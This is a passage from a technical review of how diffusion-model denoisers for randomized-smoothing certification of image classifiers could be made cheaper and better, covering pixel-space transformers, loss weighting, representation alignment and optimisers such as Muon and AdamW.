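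Large patches therefore take much less compute, but each one holds more information. A 2 × 2 patch has 12 values and a 16 × 16 patch has 768. Until recently, transformers that worked directly on large pixel patches generated poor images.

### Why compressed images don't supply the right score

The most common solution to this problem is to compress the images first. An autoencoder reduces a 256 × 256 image from 196,608 values to 4,096 "latent" values, a diffusion model learns to denoise those, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The diffusion transformer (DiT), a plain transformer from 2023, can then use 2 × 2 patches and still have only 256 tokens.

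Latent diffusion doesn't suit randomized smoothing, because the certificate assumes that the noise is added to the pixels. A latent diffusion model learns the score of clean images that are encoded first and then given Gaussian noise. The defender has to encode images that are already noisy, and the encoder changes the distribution of the noise. For example, suppose an encoder squares a single pixel value and the noise has σ = 0.5. If the clean value is 0, the encoded noisy value has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.35. If the clean value is 1, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.06. The encoded noise is no longer Gaussian or zero-mean, and its size depends on the image, so Tweedie's formula with the latent score doesn't give the posterior mean.

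A certificate based on such a denoiser would still be valid, since randomized smoothing allows any function to be applied after the noise is added, but it would probably be poor. The encoder was also trained on clean photographs rather than very noisy images.

The defender could instead encode the clean image and add Gaussian noise to the latent values. The theorem would then certify a radius in latent space, but an attacker changes pixels. Converting a latent radius to a pixel radius requires a bound on how much the encoder can amplify a change in the image. If it can amplify a change up to 20 times, a latent radius of 1 guarantees a pixel radius of only 0.05. Such bounds are hard to prove for ordinary networks, and those that can be proved tend to be very loose.

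Compression also saves less in one-step denoising than in image generation. *There Is No VAE* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 119 gigaflops (billions of operations) for one run of the largest DiT and 312 for the autoencoder. A generator runs DiT hundreds of times per picture and decodes once, so the autoencoder adds little to the total computation. A smoothed classifier would run DiT only once per noisy copy, but would have to encode and decode every copy. The autoencoder would also lose some detail. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (Crowson, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) shows visible damage to an image passed through a standard autoencoder.

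### A U-Net that keeps its numbers in check

In *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023), Karras, Aittala and colleagues kept the overall structure of Dhariwal and Nichol's U-Net but redesigned its layers after noticing that its weights and activations (the values that layers pass on) grew throughout training. The new layers divide each output by the length of the weight vector that produced it, so a layer can't enlarge its input on average.

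Because the length of a weight vector no longer affects the output, every update is perpendicular to the vector and makes it longer. An update of size 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 10 by only 0.6 degrees. Learning therefore slows down in an uncontrolled way, and at different rates in different layers. Karras and colleagues solve this by resetting every weight vector to a fixed length before each update.

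On 512 × 512 ImageNet images, the full set of changes lowered the FID from 8.00 to 2.56 and slightly reduced the computation per run, from 110 gigaflops to 102. Dividing the layer outputs produced the largest drop in FID, from 6.96 to 3.75.

This network also beat VDM++, the previous best unguided diffusion model, with about a fifth of the computation per run, and Karras and colleagues report a similar saving in training computation. Part of that saving comes from compression, because their network worked on latent values and VDM++ worked on pixels. Their only test on pixels used 64 × 64 images, where the FID fell from 2.22 to 1.58 at about the same network size. This result is the most relevant to smoothing, although the images are much smaller than the usual ImageNet crops.

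### Attention to neighbours only

The hourglass transformer from Crowson and colleagues is a transformer shaped like a U-Net. It cuts a 256 × 256 image into 4 × 4 patches, which makes 4,096 tokens, then merges groups of four tokens to leave 1,024, and again to leave 256. Only these 256 tokens all attend to one another. At the finer levels, each token attends only to its neighbours. If each token attended to 49 neighbours, for example, the finest level would have about 200,000 pairs, instead of 16.8 million with full attention.

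Each doubling of the resolution adds one more level of neighbour attention, so total computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels rather than to its square. Crowson and colleagues could therefore train directly on 1024 × 1024 face images. They report that even at 128 × 128, the design needs much less computation than DiT, with competitive image quality. The saving comes from less computation per update, since they generally trained for 400,000 updates, following DiT's recipe.

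### Predicting the clean image

In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) found a way to use a plain transformer with large pixel patches. Their network, JiT (short for "just image transformers"), outputs the clean image, whereas many diffusion models output the noise, or a velocity that mixes the noise with the image. Given the noisy image and the noise level, any of these outputs can be calculated from the others.

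They argue that clean images lie near a low-dimensional set, while noise fills every dimension. Suppose that a patch has 768 values and the network can pass on only 128 numbers about it. If the network has to output the noise, it can describe at most 128 directions of it, and the noise in the other 640 stays in the picture. If it has to output the clean patch, it can discard the noise and use the 128 numbers for the directions in which clean patches vary most. It still loses some fine detail.

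Li and He first tested this on artificial data. They placed two-dimensional points in a space of 2, 8, 16 or 512 dimensions and trained small networks with 256 units per layer to generate them. Networks that output noise or velocity did poorly at 16 dimensions and failed completely at 512. The network that output clean points still worked at 512, even though its layers were too narrow to carry all 512 values.

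They then trained the same transformer on ImageNet at two resolutions. The table gives the FID for each type of output. All six networks used the same loss, measured on the velocity.

| Image size | Patch size | Values per patch | Clean image | Noise | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4 × 4 | 48 | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 |
| 256 × 256 | 16 × 16 | 768 | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 |

The type of output hardly matters with small patches, but with large ones only the network that outputs the clean image generates usable pictures. Changing the loss or the mix of noise levels did not fix the other two. Li and He also passed each 768-value patch through a bottleneck as it entered the network. Generation did not collapse even with a bottleneck of 16 numbers per patch, and bottlenecks of 32 to 512 numbers could improve the FID by up to 1.3. This is good evidence that the network doesn't need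 most of what is in a noisy patch.

JiT's compute barely depends on the resolution if the patches grow with the image. A small version needs 25 gigaflops at 256 × 256, 26 at 512 × 512 and 30 at 1024 × 1024, and its FID rises only from 4.37 to 4.82. Li and He double the noise each time they double the resolution, which keeps the signal-to-noise ratio about the same.

After longer training, the small version reached an FID of 3.66 at 256 × 256, compared with 4.59 for the 2021 U-Net. (Li and He's table lists 7.72 for the U-Net, but that is its score at 512 × 512.) The U-Net requires 1,120 gigaflops per run. After accounting for the number of images each network processed in training, JiT used about a thirtieth of the U-Net's computation. The comparison is rough because the two scores were obtained with different kinds of guidance, a technique that steers generation towards a chosen class.

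JiT would be easy to use for smoothing. Its input is tx + (1 − t)z, where z is noise of standard deviation 1, so the defender divides the noisy image by 1 + σ and sets t = 1/(1 + σ). The output then estimates the posterior mean without any conversion. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual, about 42% of JiT's training images had noise between the smoothing levels 0.25 and 1.0. The network normally receives a class label, which the defender doesn't know, but it can run without one because Li and He left the label out for 10% of the training images.

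A network that needs less computation would also speed up certification. Zhang and colleagues took 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 copies of an ImageNet picture. If their denoiser needed as much computation as the 2021 U-Net and running time scaled with computation, the small JiT would take about 12 seconds, roughly as long as their classifier took.

### Pretraining and other pixel-space work

Lei and colleagues reduce training time by splitting training into two stages. They first train an encoder, the front half of the network, to produce similar internal representations for altered versions of the same image, and for copies of an image with the same noise added at neighbouring strengths. They then attach an untrained decoder and train the whole network to denoise. The first stage adapts rRCM, which was designed to classify noisy images directly for certification.

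The new method's two stages took 57 and 139 hours on eight H200 cards. DiT took 506 hours on the same hardware, plus 160 for its autoencoder, and had a slightly worse FID. The new method needed 29% of DiT's total time, or 39% if the autoencoder is downloaded instead of trained. In a separate test on 224 × 224 images, pretraining lowered the FID from 59.7 to 41.4.

The table compares networks on 256 × 256 ImageNet images. All the FIDs are for images generated with guidance. "Passes" is the number of passes through the training set used to train the denoising network. The two networks from Lei and colleagues also had 480 passes of pretraining.

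| Network | Works on | Parameters (millions) | Gigaflops per run | Passes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol, U-Net | pixels | 554 | 1,120 | 396 | 4.59 |
| DiT, largest | latent values | 675 + 84 | 119 + 312 | 1,400 | 2.27 |
| Li and He, small | pixels | 131 | 25 | 600 | 3.66 |
| Li and He, largest | pixels | 2,000 | 383 | 600 | 1.82 |
| Lei and colleagues, medium | pixels | 583 | 128 | 800 | 2.04 |
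| Lei and colleagues, largest | pixels | 1,391 | 321 | 1,600 | 1.58 |

Lei and colleagues write that their largest network beats Li and He's "by a large margin", but they trained it for much longer. After 600 passes, its FID was 1.75, only slightly better than Li and He's 1.82.

Some work aims to reduce the number of sampling steps instead of the FID. *Rethinking Pixel Mean Flows via Interval Denoiser* (Zaytsev, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2026) trains a pixel-space network that receives two noise levels, the current one and a target. The network estimates the posterior mean when the two levels are equal, and the point where a deterministic sampler would end up when the target is zero. It generates ImageNet images with an FID of 4.55 in one step and 3.98 in two.

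This could be useful for smoothing, because Li, Chen and colleagues found slightly higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a deterministic sampler than with one-step denoising. Such a sampler runs its network many times for each noisy copy, whereas the new network would run once. Zaytsev and colleagues tested the new network only on image generation.

A defender could also use a large published denoiser to train a smaller one. In *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images*, Koutlis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) have the published network denoise random noise step by step and train a new network of any design to match each step. On CIFAR-10, new networks a quarter of the size did better than the same networks trained on real images. On ImageNet, a full-sized one had an FID of 5.58, 1.92 worse than with ordinary training. The method saves storage more than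 computation, since the published network has to run throughout training. In the ImageNet experiment, the published network used guidance, which a defender would have to switch off because guided outputs are not posterior means.

### Whether better pictures mean better denoising

Nearly all of these gains are improvements in FID, which measures the result of many denoising steps, whereas smoothing usually takes one step at a fairly high noise level. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*, tested how closely FID and denoising error are related. They trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and on small pictures of faces, varying the loss and the form of the output, then measured both on test images.

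Networks with better FIDs generally also had lower denoising errors at every noise level. The exception was a set of ten networks, each trained on a tenth of the noise range. Their FID was about as good as a single shared network's, but they denoised worse except when the noise was very weak. The shared network was better at the noise levels used for smoothing, which agrees with results from Lee and from Carlini and colleagues.

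The study also limits Li and He's conclusion. On these small images, networks that output a velocity usually did better than those that output the clean image. Velocity also did slightly better in Li and He's own results at 64 × 64. Predicting the clean image seems to help only when patches hold more values than the network can carry.

Gagneux and colleagues then deliberately damaged a good denoiser. Each type of damage lowered its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared error, by 10% during one part of the generation process. A fall from 30 to 27, for example, means the squared error doubles. A checkerboard pattern of single pixels made no noticeable difference to the pictures because later steps removed it, but a pattern of 4 × 4 squares near the end raised the FID sharply. Making the whole image brighter or darker produced washed-out pictures but hardly changed the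 FID.

FID can therefore miss errors that matter to a smoothed classifier. One-step denoising has no later steps to remove a checkerboard pattern, so the classifier would receive it. A new network with a better FID is likely to denoise better, but its FID can't be used to predict how many points of certified accuracy it would add.

There is little direct evidence on whether newer diffusion models improve certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Li, Chen and colleagues gained about 3 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by switching to the 2022 EDM model. On ImageNet, certified results from 2022 (Carlini and colleagues) to December 2025 (dual randomized smoothing) relied on Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 U-Net. It is still unknown how the newer pixel-space transformers would perform in a certified classifier, but one of Li and He's larger networks is public, so a defender could test it without training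 anything.

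## Training objectives and optimisers

Lee's second suggested remedy, a faster optimisation algorithm, could mean faster training of the score network, which many researchers have worked on since. Some changed the training loss, and others changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates to the network's weights.

### Why the target is hard to learn

In denoising score matching on cropped ImageNet images, the regression target has a mean squared length of about 150,000 at σ = 1 and 1.5 billion at σ = 0.01. Song and Ermon weight the loss by σ² to correct this imbalance, which in effect makes the target z, the added noise rescaled to standard deviation 1.

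Even after rescaling, no network can predict the target z exactly, because several clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The lowest possible loss is the unavoidable denoising error divided by σ². For the imaginary CIFAR-10 denoiser that preserves 30 directions at σ = 0.5, this is 7.5/0.25, or 30. If the network's own errors add 3, the loss is 33, and halving that contribution lowers it only to 31.5. Training has to find such small improvements from noisy gradients.

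The noise levels also interfere with each other because they share the same weights. Hang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Diffusion Training via Min-SNR Weighting Strategy*, fine-tuned a diffusion model on narrow ranges of noise, such as timesteps 200 to 300 out of 1,000. This improved denoising at nearby noise levels but often worsened it at distant ones. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that joint training improves each level, because the levels can share many features and still require conflicting changes to a trained network's weights.

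### Choosing and weighting the noise levels

*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), which introduced EDM, compared the loss at each noise level before and after training and found that training reduced it significantly only at intermediate levels. Very faint noise is hard to detect and hardly matters. Under very strong noise, the right answer is close to the average of the whole dataset, and any single training image is a poor guide to that average. EDM therefore draws log σ from a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2, which concentrates training on intermediate levels. *Evaluating the design space of diffusion-based generative models* (2024) gave a theoretical argument that this kind of bell-shaped weighting leads to the best rate of convergence.

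Hang and colleagues changed the loss weights instead. They first tried computing the weights that best reconciled the different noise levels at every update, but this was slow and the weights were unstable. Their fixed rule, Min-SNR, uses the signal-to-noise ratio (1/σ² in this report's notation), capped at 5.

The table compares the weights that three methods put on squared error in the clean image. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the smoothing levels 0.25 and 1.0 appear as 0.5 and 2.0.

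| Method | Weight | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain regression on the noise | 1/σ² | 2,500 | 4 | 0.25 |
| EDM | 1/σ² + 4 | 2,504 | 8 | 4.25 |
| Min-SNR | the smaller of 1/σ² and 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 |

Min-SNR is identical to plain regression on the noise across the smoothing range. It differs only below σ = 0.45, where it gives faint noise less weight in training.

On compressed 256 × 256 ImageNet images, a transformer that predicted the clean image reached an FID of 10 about 3.4 times as fast with Min-SNR loss weighting as with earlier weightings. The gain was much smaller for a U-Net that predicted the noise. It reached an FID of 4.21 after a million updates with the ordinary loss and 4.24 after 800,000 with Min-SNR, which is about a fifth less training. The U-Net result is the better guide for score networks like Lee's, because their loss already amounts to regression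 on the noise.

EDM's weights equalise the loss across noise levels only at the start of training. In their 2023 redesign, Karras and colleagues let the weights change during training, treating each noise level as a separate task. In effect, a level's weight becomes the inverse of its current loss. But a high loss can mean either that the network fits badly or that the task is inherently uncertain.

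In *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate the lowest possible loss at each noise level and train most at the levels where the network's loss is furthest above that minimum. On CIFAR-10, this improved EDM's FID from 1.98 to 1.94, while the 2023 schedule from Karras and colleagues made it slightly worse (2.09). On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, FID improved from 2.44 to 2.25.

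Their estimate of the lowest possible loss is less useful for smoothing because it treats the training images as the only images that exist. At the noise levels used for smoothing, a network could reach that loss only by memorising the training set. They also found that FID improved when a network gave up some accuracy at intermediate noise to fit better at lower noise. This trade would hurt a defender who smooths at those intermediate levels.

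### Averaging the target over a batch

In *Stable Target Field for Reduced Variance Score Estimation in Diffusion Models*, Xu, Tong and Jaakkola (2023) reduce the randomness in the training target. They add noise to one image from a large reference batch to get a noisy image y, then average the targets that all the images in the batch would have given, weighting each by the relative probability that its image produced y.

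In the two-value example, with σ = 0.5 and y = 0.3, the ordinary target is either 2.8 or −5.2. A reference batch with equal numbers of −1s and +1s always gives the true score, 2.13.

Averaging introduces no bias if the source image is a random member of the batch, as it is in Xu, Tong and Jaakkola's method, although they write that it introduces a bias that shrinks as the batch grows. Given the batch and the noisy image, these are exactly the probabilities that each image was the source. The new target is therefore the mean of the ordinary target given the batch, so both have the same average for any y, but the new one varies less.

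On CIFAR-10, the method took 25 hours on two A100 GPUs to match the results that the ordinary loss reached in 90. The speed-up was smaller on 64 × 64 face images. The method also lowered EDM's FID on CIFAR-10 from 1.98 to 1.90.

A denoiser for smoothing would probably gain very little from averaging the targets. At the noise levels used for smoothing, the source image has nearly all the weight, so the average is practically the original target. Xu, Tong and Jaakkola likewise find little variance to remove at low noise. Their gains come at stronger noise, where many training images are plausible sources. A one-step denoiser never uses those noise levels, although an image generator has to learn them.

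### Borrowing features from a trained encoder

The largest reported speed-up comes from adding a second objective. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, noticed that diffusion transformers slowly develop internal features resembling those of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. Their method, REPA, provides those features from the start. DINOv2 processes the clean image while the diffusion model processes the noisy one, and the loss becomes

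denoising loss − λ × (average similarity between the two sets of features, patch by patch).

A small trainable network first translates the diffusion model's features into DINOv2's format. The constant λ sets the balance between the two goals.

With REPA, a large transformer needed fewer than 400,000 updates to match the image quality that the same design reached after 7 million without it, a speed-up of more than 17.5 times. This comparison counts only updates and excludes the compute used to train DINOv2. The final improvement in image quality was more modest, with FID falling from 2.06 to 1.80 under ordinary guidance.

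Later work found that the benefit of alignment fades. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) measured the angle between the gradients of the two objectives. The gradients point in similar directions early in training, then become unrelated and finally oppose each other, so the paper recommends stopping the alignment early. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) found that the benefit comes from the encoder's spatial structure (how its patches relate to one another) rather than its global information about the image. Two small changes that emphasise this structure sped up training further.

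All the speed-ups from Yu and colleagues are for compressed images, whereas a smoothing denoiser has to work on pixels. The evidence there is mixed:

- *PixelDiT* (2025) reports an FID of 2.36 with REPA and 6.58 without it after 80 passes through ImageNet. After 160 passes the figures were 1.97 and 4.33.
- *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes experiments with Li and He's JiT in which ordinary REPA could make the FID worse late in training and reduce the variety of the images.
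- *RouteREPA* (2026) found that aligning JiT's features made it harder to reconstruct the image from them, which did not happen in a version of JiT for compressed images. It sends different features to the two objectives, and needed fewer than 100 passes to match a large JiT trained for 600.

DINOv2's features describe what is in a picture better than they describe its exact pixels. JiT has to carry both kinds of information through the same layers, which may be why its performance suffers more. Information about content could help a denoiser whose output goes to a classifier, but FID doesn't measure whether it does.

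### From Adam to Muon

Lee trained with Adam, and most diffusion models use it or its close relative AdamW. For each weight θ with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

It then updates the weight by

θ ← θ − η m/(√v + δ),

where η is the learning rate and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The average m smooths out noise in the gradient, and dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients steps of similar size to the rest. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each update.

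Adam treats each weight separately, although most of a network's weights belong to matrices. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix might have a constant gradient with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). This gradient has strength 10 in the direction where the two inputs rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Adam divides each entry by its own size and gets a matrix of ones, which has no component in the weaker direction.

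Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, accumulates the matrices L = ΣGGᵀ and R = ΣGᵀG from the gradient G and uses L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) as its step. After one gradient like the one above, the step is the identity matrix, which moves equally far in both directions. SOAP uses the same two matrices to find the important directions, rotates the gradient to line up with them, applies Adam there and rotates back. To save time, it recalculates the directions only every few updates.

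Muon doesn't need L or R. The running average of the gradient, M, can always be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so that every direction has a strength of about 1. Five rounds of matrix multiplication are enough. Muon applies only to matrices inside the network, and AdamW handles the remaining weights. Boosting weak directions helps if they contain useful information, but it could also amplify noise.

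### How much the new optimisers save

Schaipp (2025), in *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*, trained a U-Net with about 23 million parameters to denoise simulated fluid flow. After 26,600 updates, Muon and SOAP gave losses 18% lower than AdamW's, but took 1.45 and 1.72 times as long per pass through the data, respectively. AdamW had not reached their losses after twice as many updates, so both methods needed less than half as many updates as AdamW to reach the same loss, and less time.

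The result did not carry over to a small image model. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) tuned seven optimisers equally carefully and trained a pixel-space U-Net on 64 × 64 pictures of faces. AdamW reached an FID of 6.88, compared with 8.58 for Muon and 10.52 for SOAP. MARS-M, a variant of Muon, had the best average, 6.32, but the difference from AdamW was within the variation between runs. SOAP nearly tripled the time per update and Muon doubled it, even though they added less than 1% to the arithmetic. A U-Net's convolutions involve many small matrices, which graphics cards process inefficiently.

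Li, Han and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, training text-to-image transformers with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters on 256 H100 cards. The table compares Muon with AdamW after the same number of updates in each of the three studies. FD-DINO is similar to FID but uses DINOv2's features.

| Study | Task | Result with Muon | Time per update |
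|---|---|---|---|
| Schaipp | fluid flow, small U-Net | loss 18% lower | 1.45 times |
| Bolatov and colleagues | 64 × 64 faces, small U-Net | FID 8.58, AdamW 6.88 | 2.04 times |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 512 × 512 images, large transformers | best FD-DINO 13–19% better | 1.87 times (smallest model) |

In the large models, AdamW reached intermediate losses in less wall-clock time, although Muon eventually reached a lower loss. Li, Han and colleagues therefore apply Muon's full step only at every third update and use a simple row-by-row rescaling in between. This shortened each update by 16–24% and kept most of the benefit.

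*Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (2025) reports that when training a large transformer on ImageNet, Muon was faster than AdamW early on, but the two ended up with similar results. *CMuon* (2026) cites an 8.3-billion-parameter video model for which Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in half the updates. If each Muon update took 1.87 times as long, halving the number of updates would save only about 6% of the training time.

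For one-step denoising, the loss matters more than the FID. In the experiment by Bolatov and colleagues, all seven optimisers reached denoising losses within 1.8% of each other, and SOAP's was the lowest. Most of a well-trained network's loss may be unavoidable, so a gap of 1.8% could still be a sizeable share of the avoidable error. In the imaginary case above, the gap would be about 0.6 out of an avoidable error of 3. But tripling the time per update is a lot of extra training time for that gain, and a defender training a U-Net has little reason to switch from AdamW. The case for Muon is stronger for large transformers.

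### Training only on the levels that smoothing uses

A denoiser for randomized smoothing has to work at noise levels σ between about 0.25 and 1.0, but most training examples for general-purpose diffusion models fall outside this range. With the standard 1,000-step linear schedule from Ho and colleagues, about 25% of training examples fall in the range, 15% have less noise and 60% have more. With EDM, about 28% fall in the range, 66% have less noise and 6% have more.

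The joint-training experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests dropping the strongest noise from training. Leaving out levels above σ = 1.0 barely changed accuracy, whereas training on only the three smoothing levels lowered it, so the low and in-between levels seem worth keeping. With the linear schedule, dropping the levels above σ = 1.0 would give the network the same number of useful examples in 40% of the updates, but with EDM it would barely reduce the number of updates needed.

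This saving is an estimate. Carlini and colleagues compared accuracy after training, only on CIFAR-10, and didn't compare how long each network took to reach a given accuracy. Briefly fine-tuning a published full-range model on the smoothing levels would take less compute. The experiment by Hang and colleagues suggests that the model would improve at those levels and get worse at distant ones, which a one-step denoiser doesn't use.
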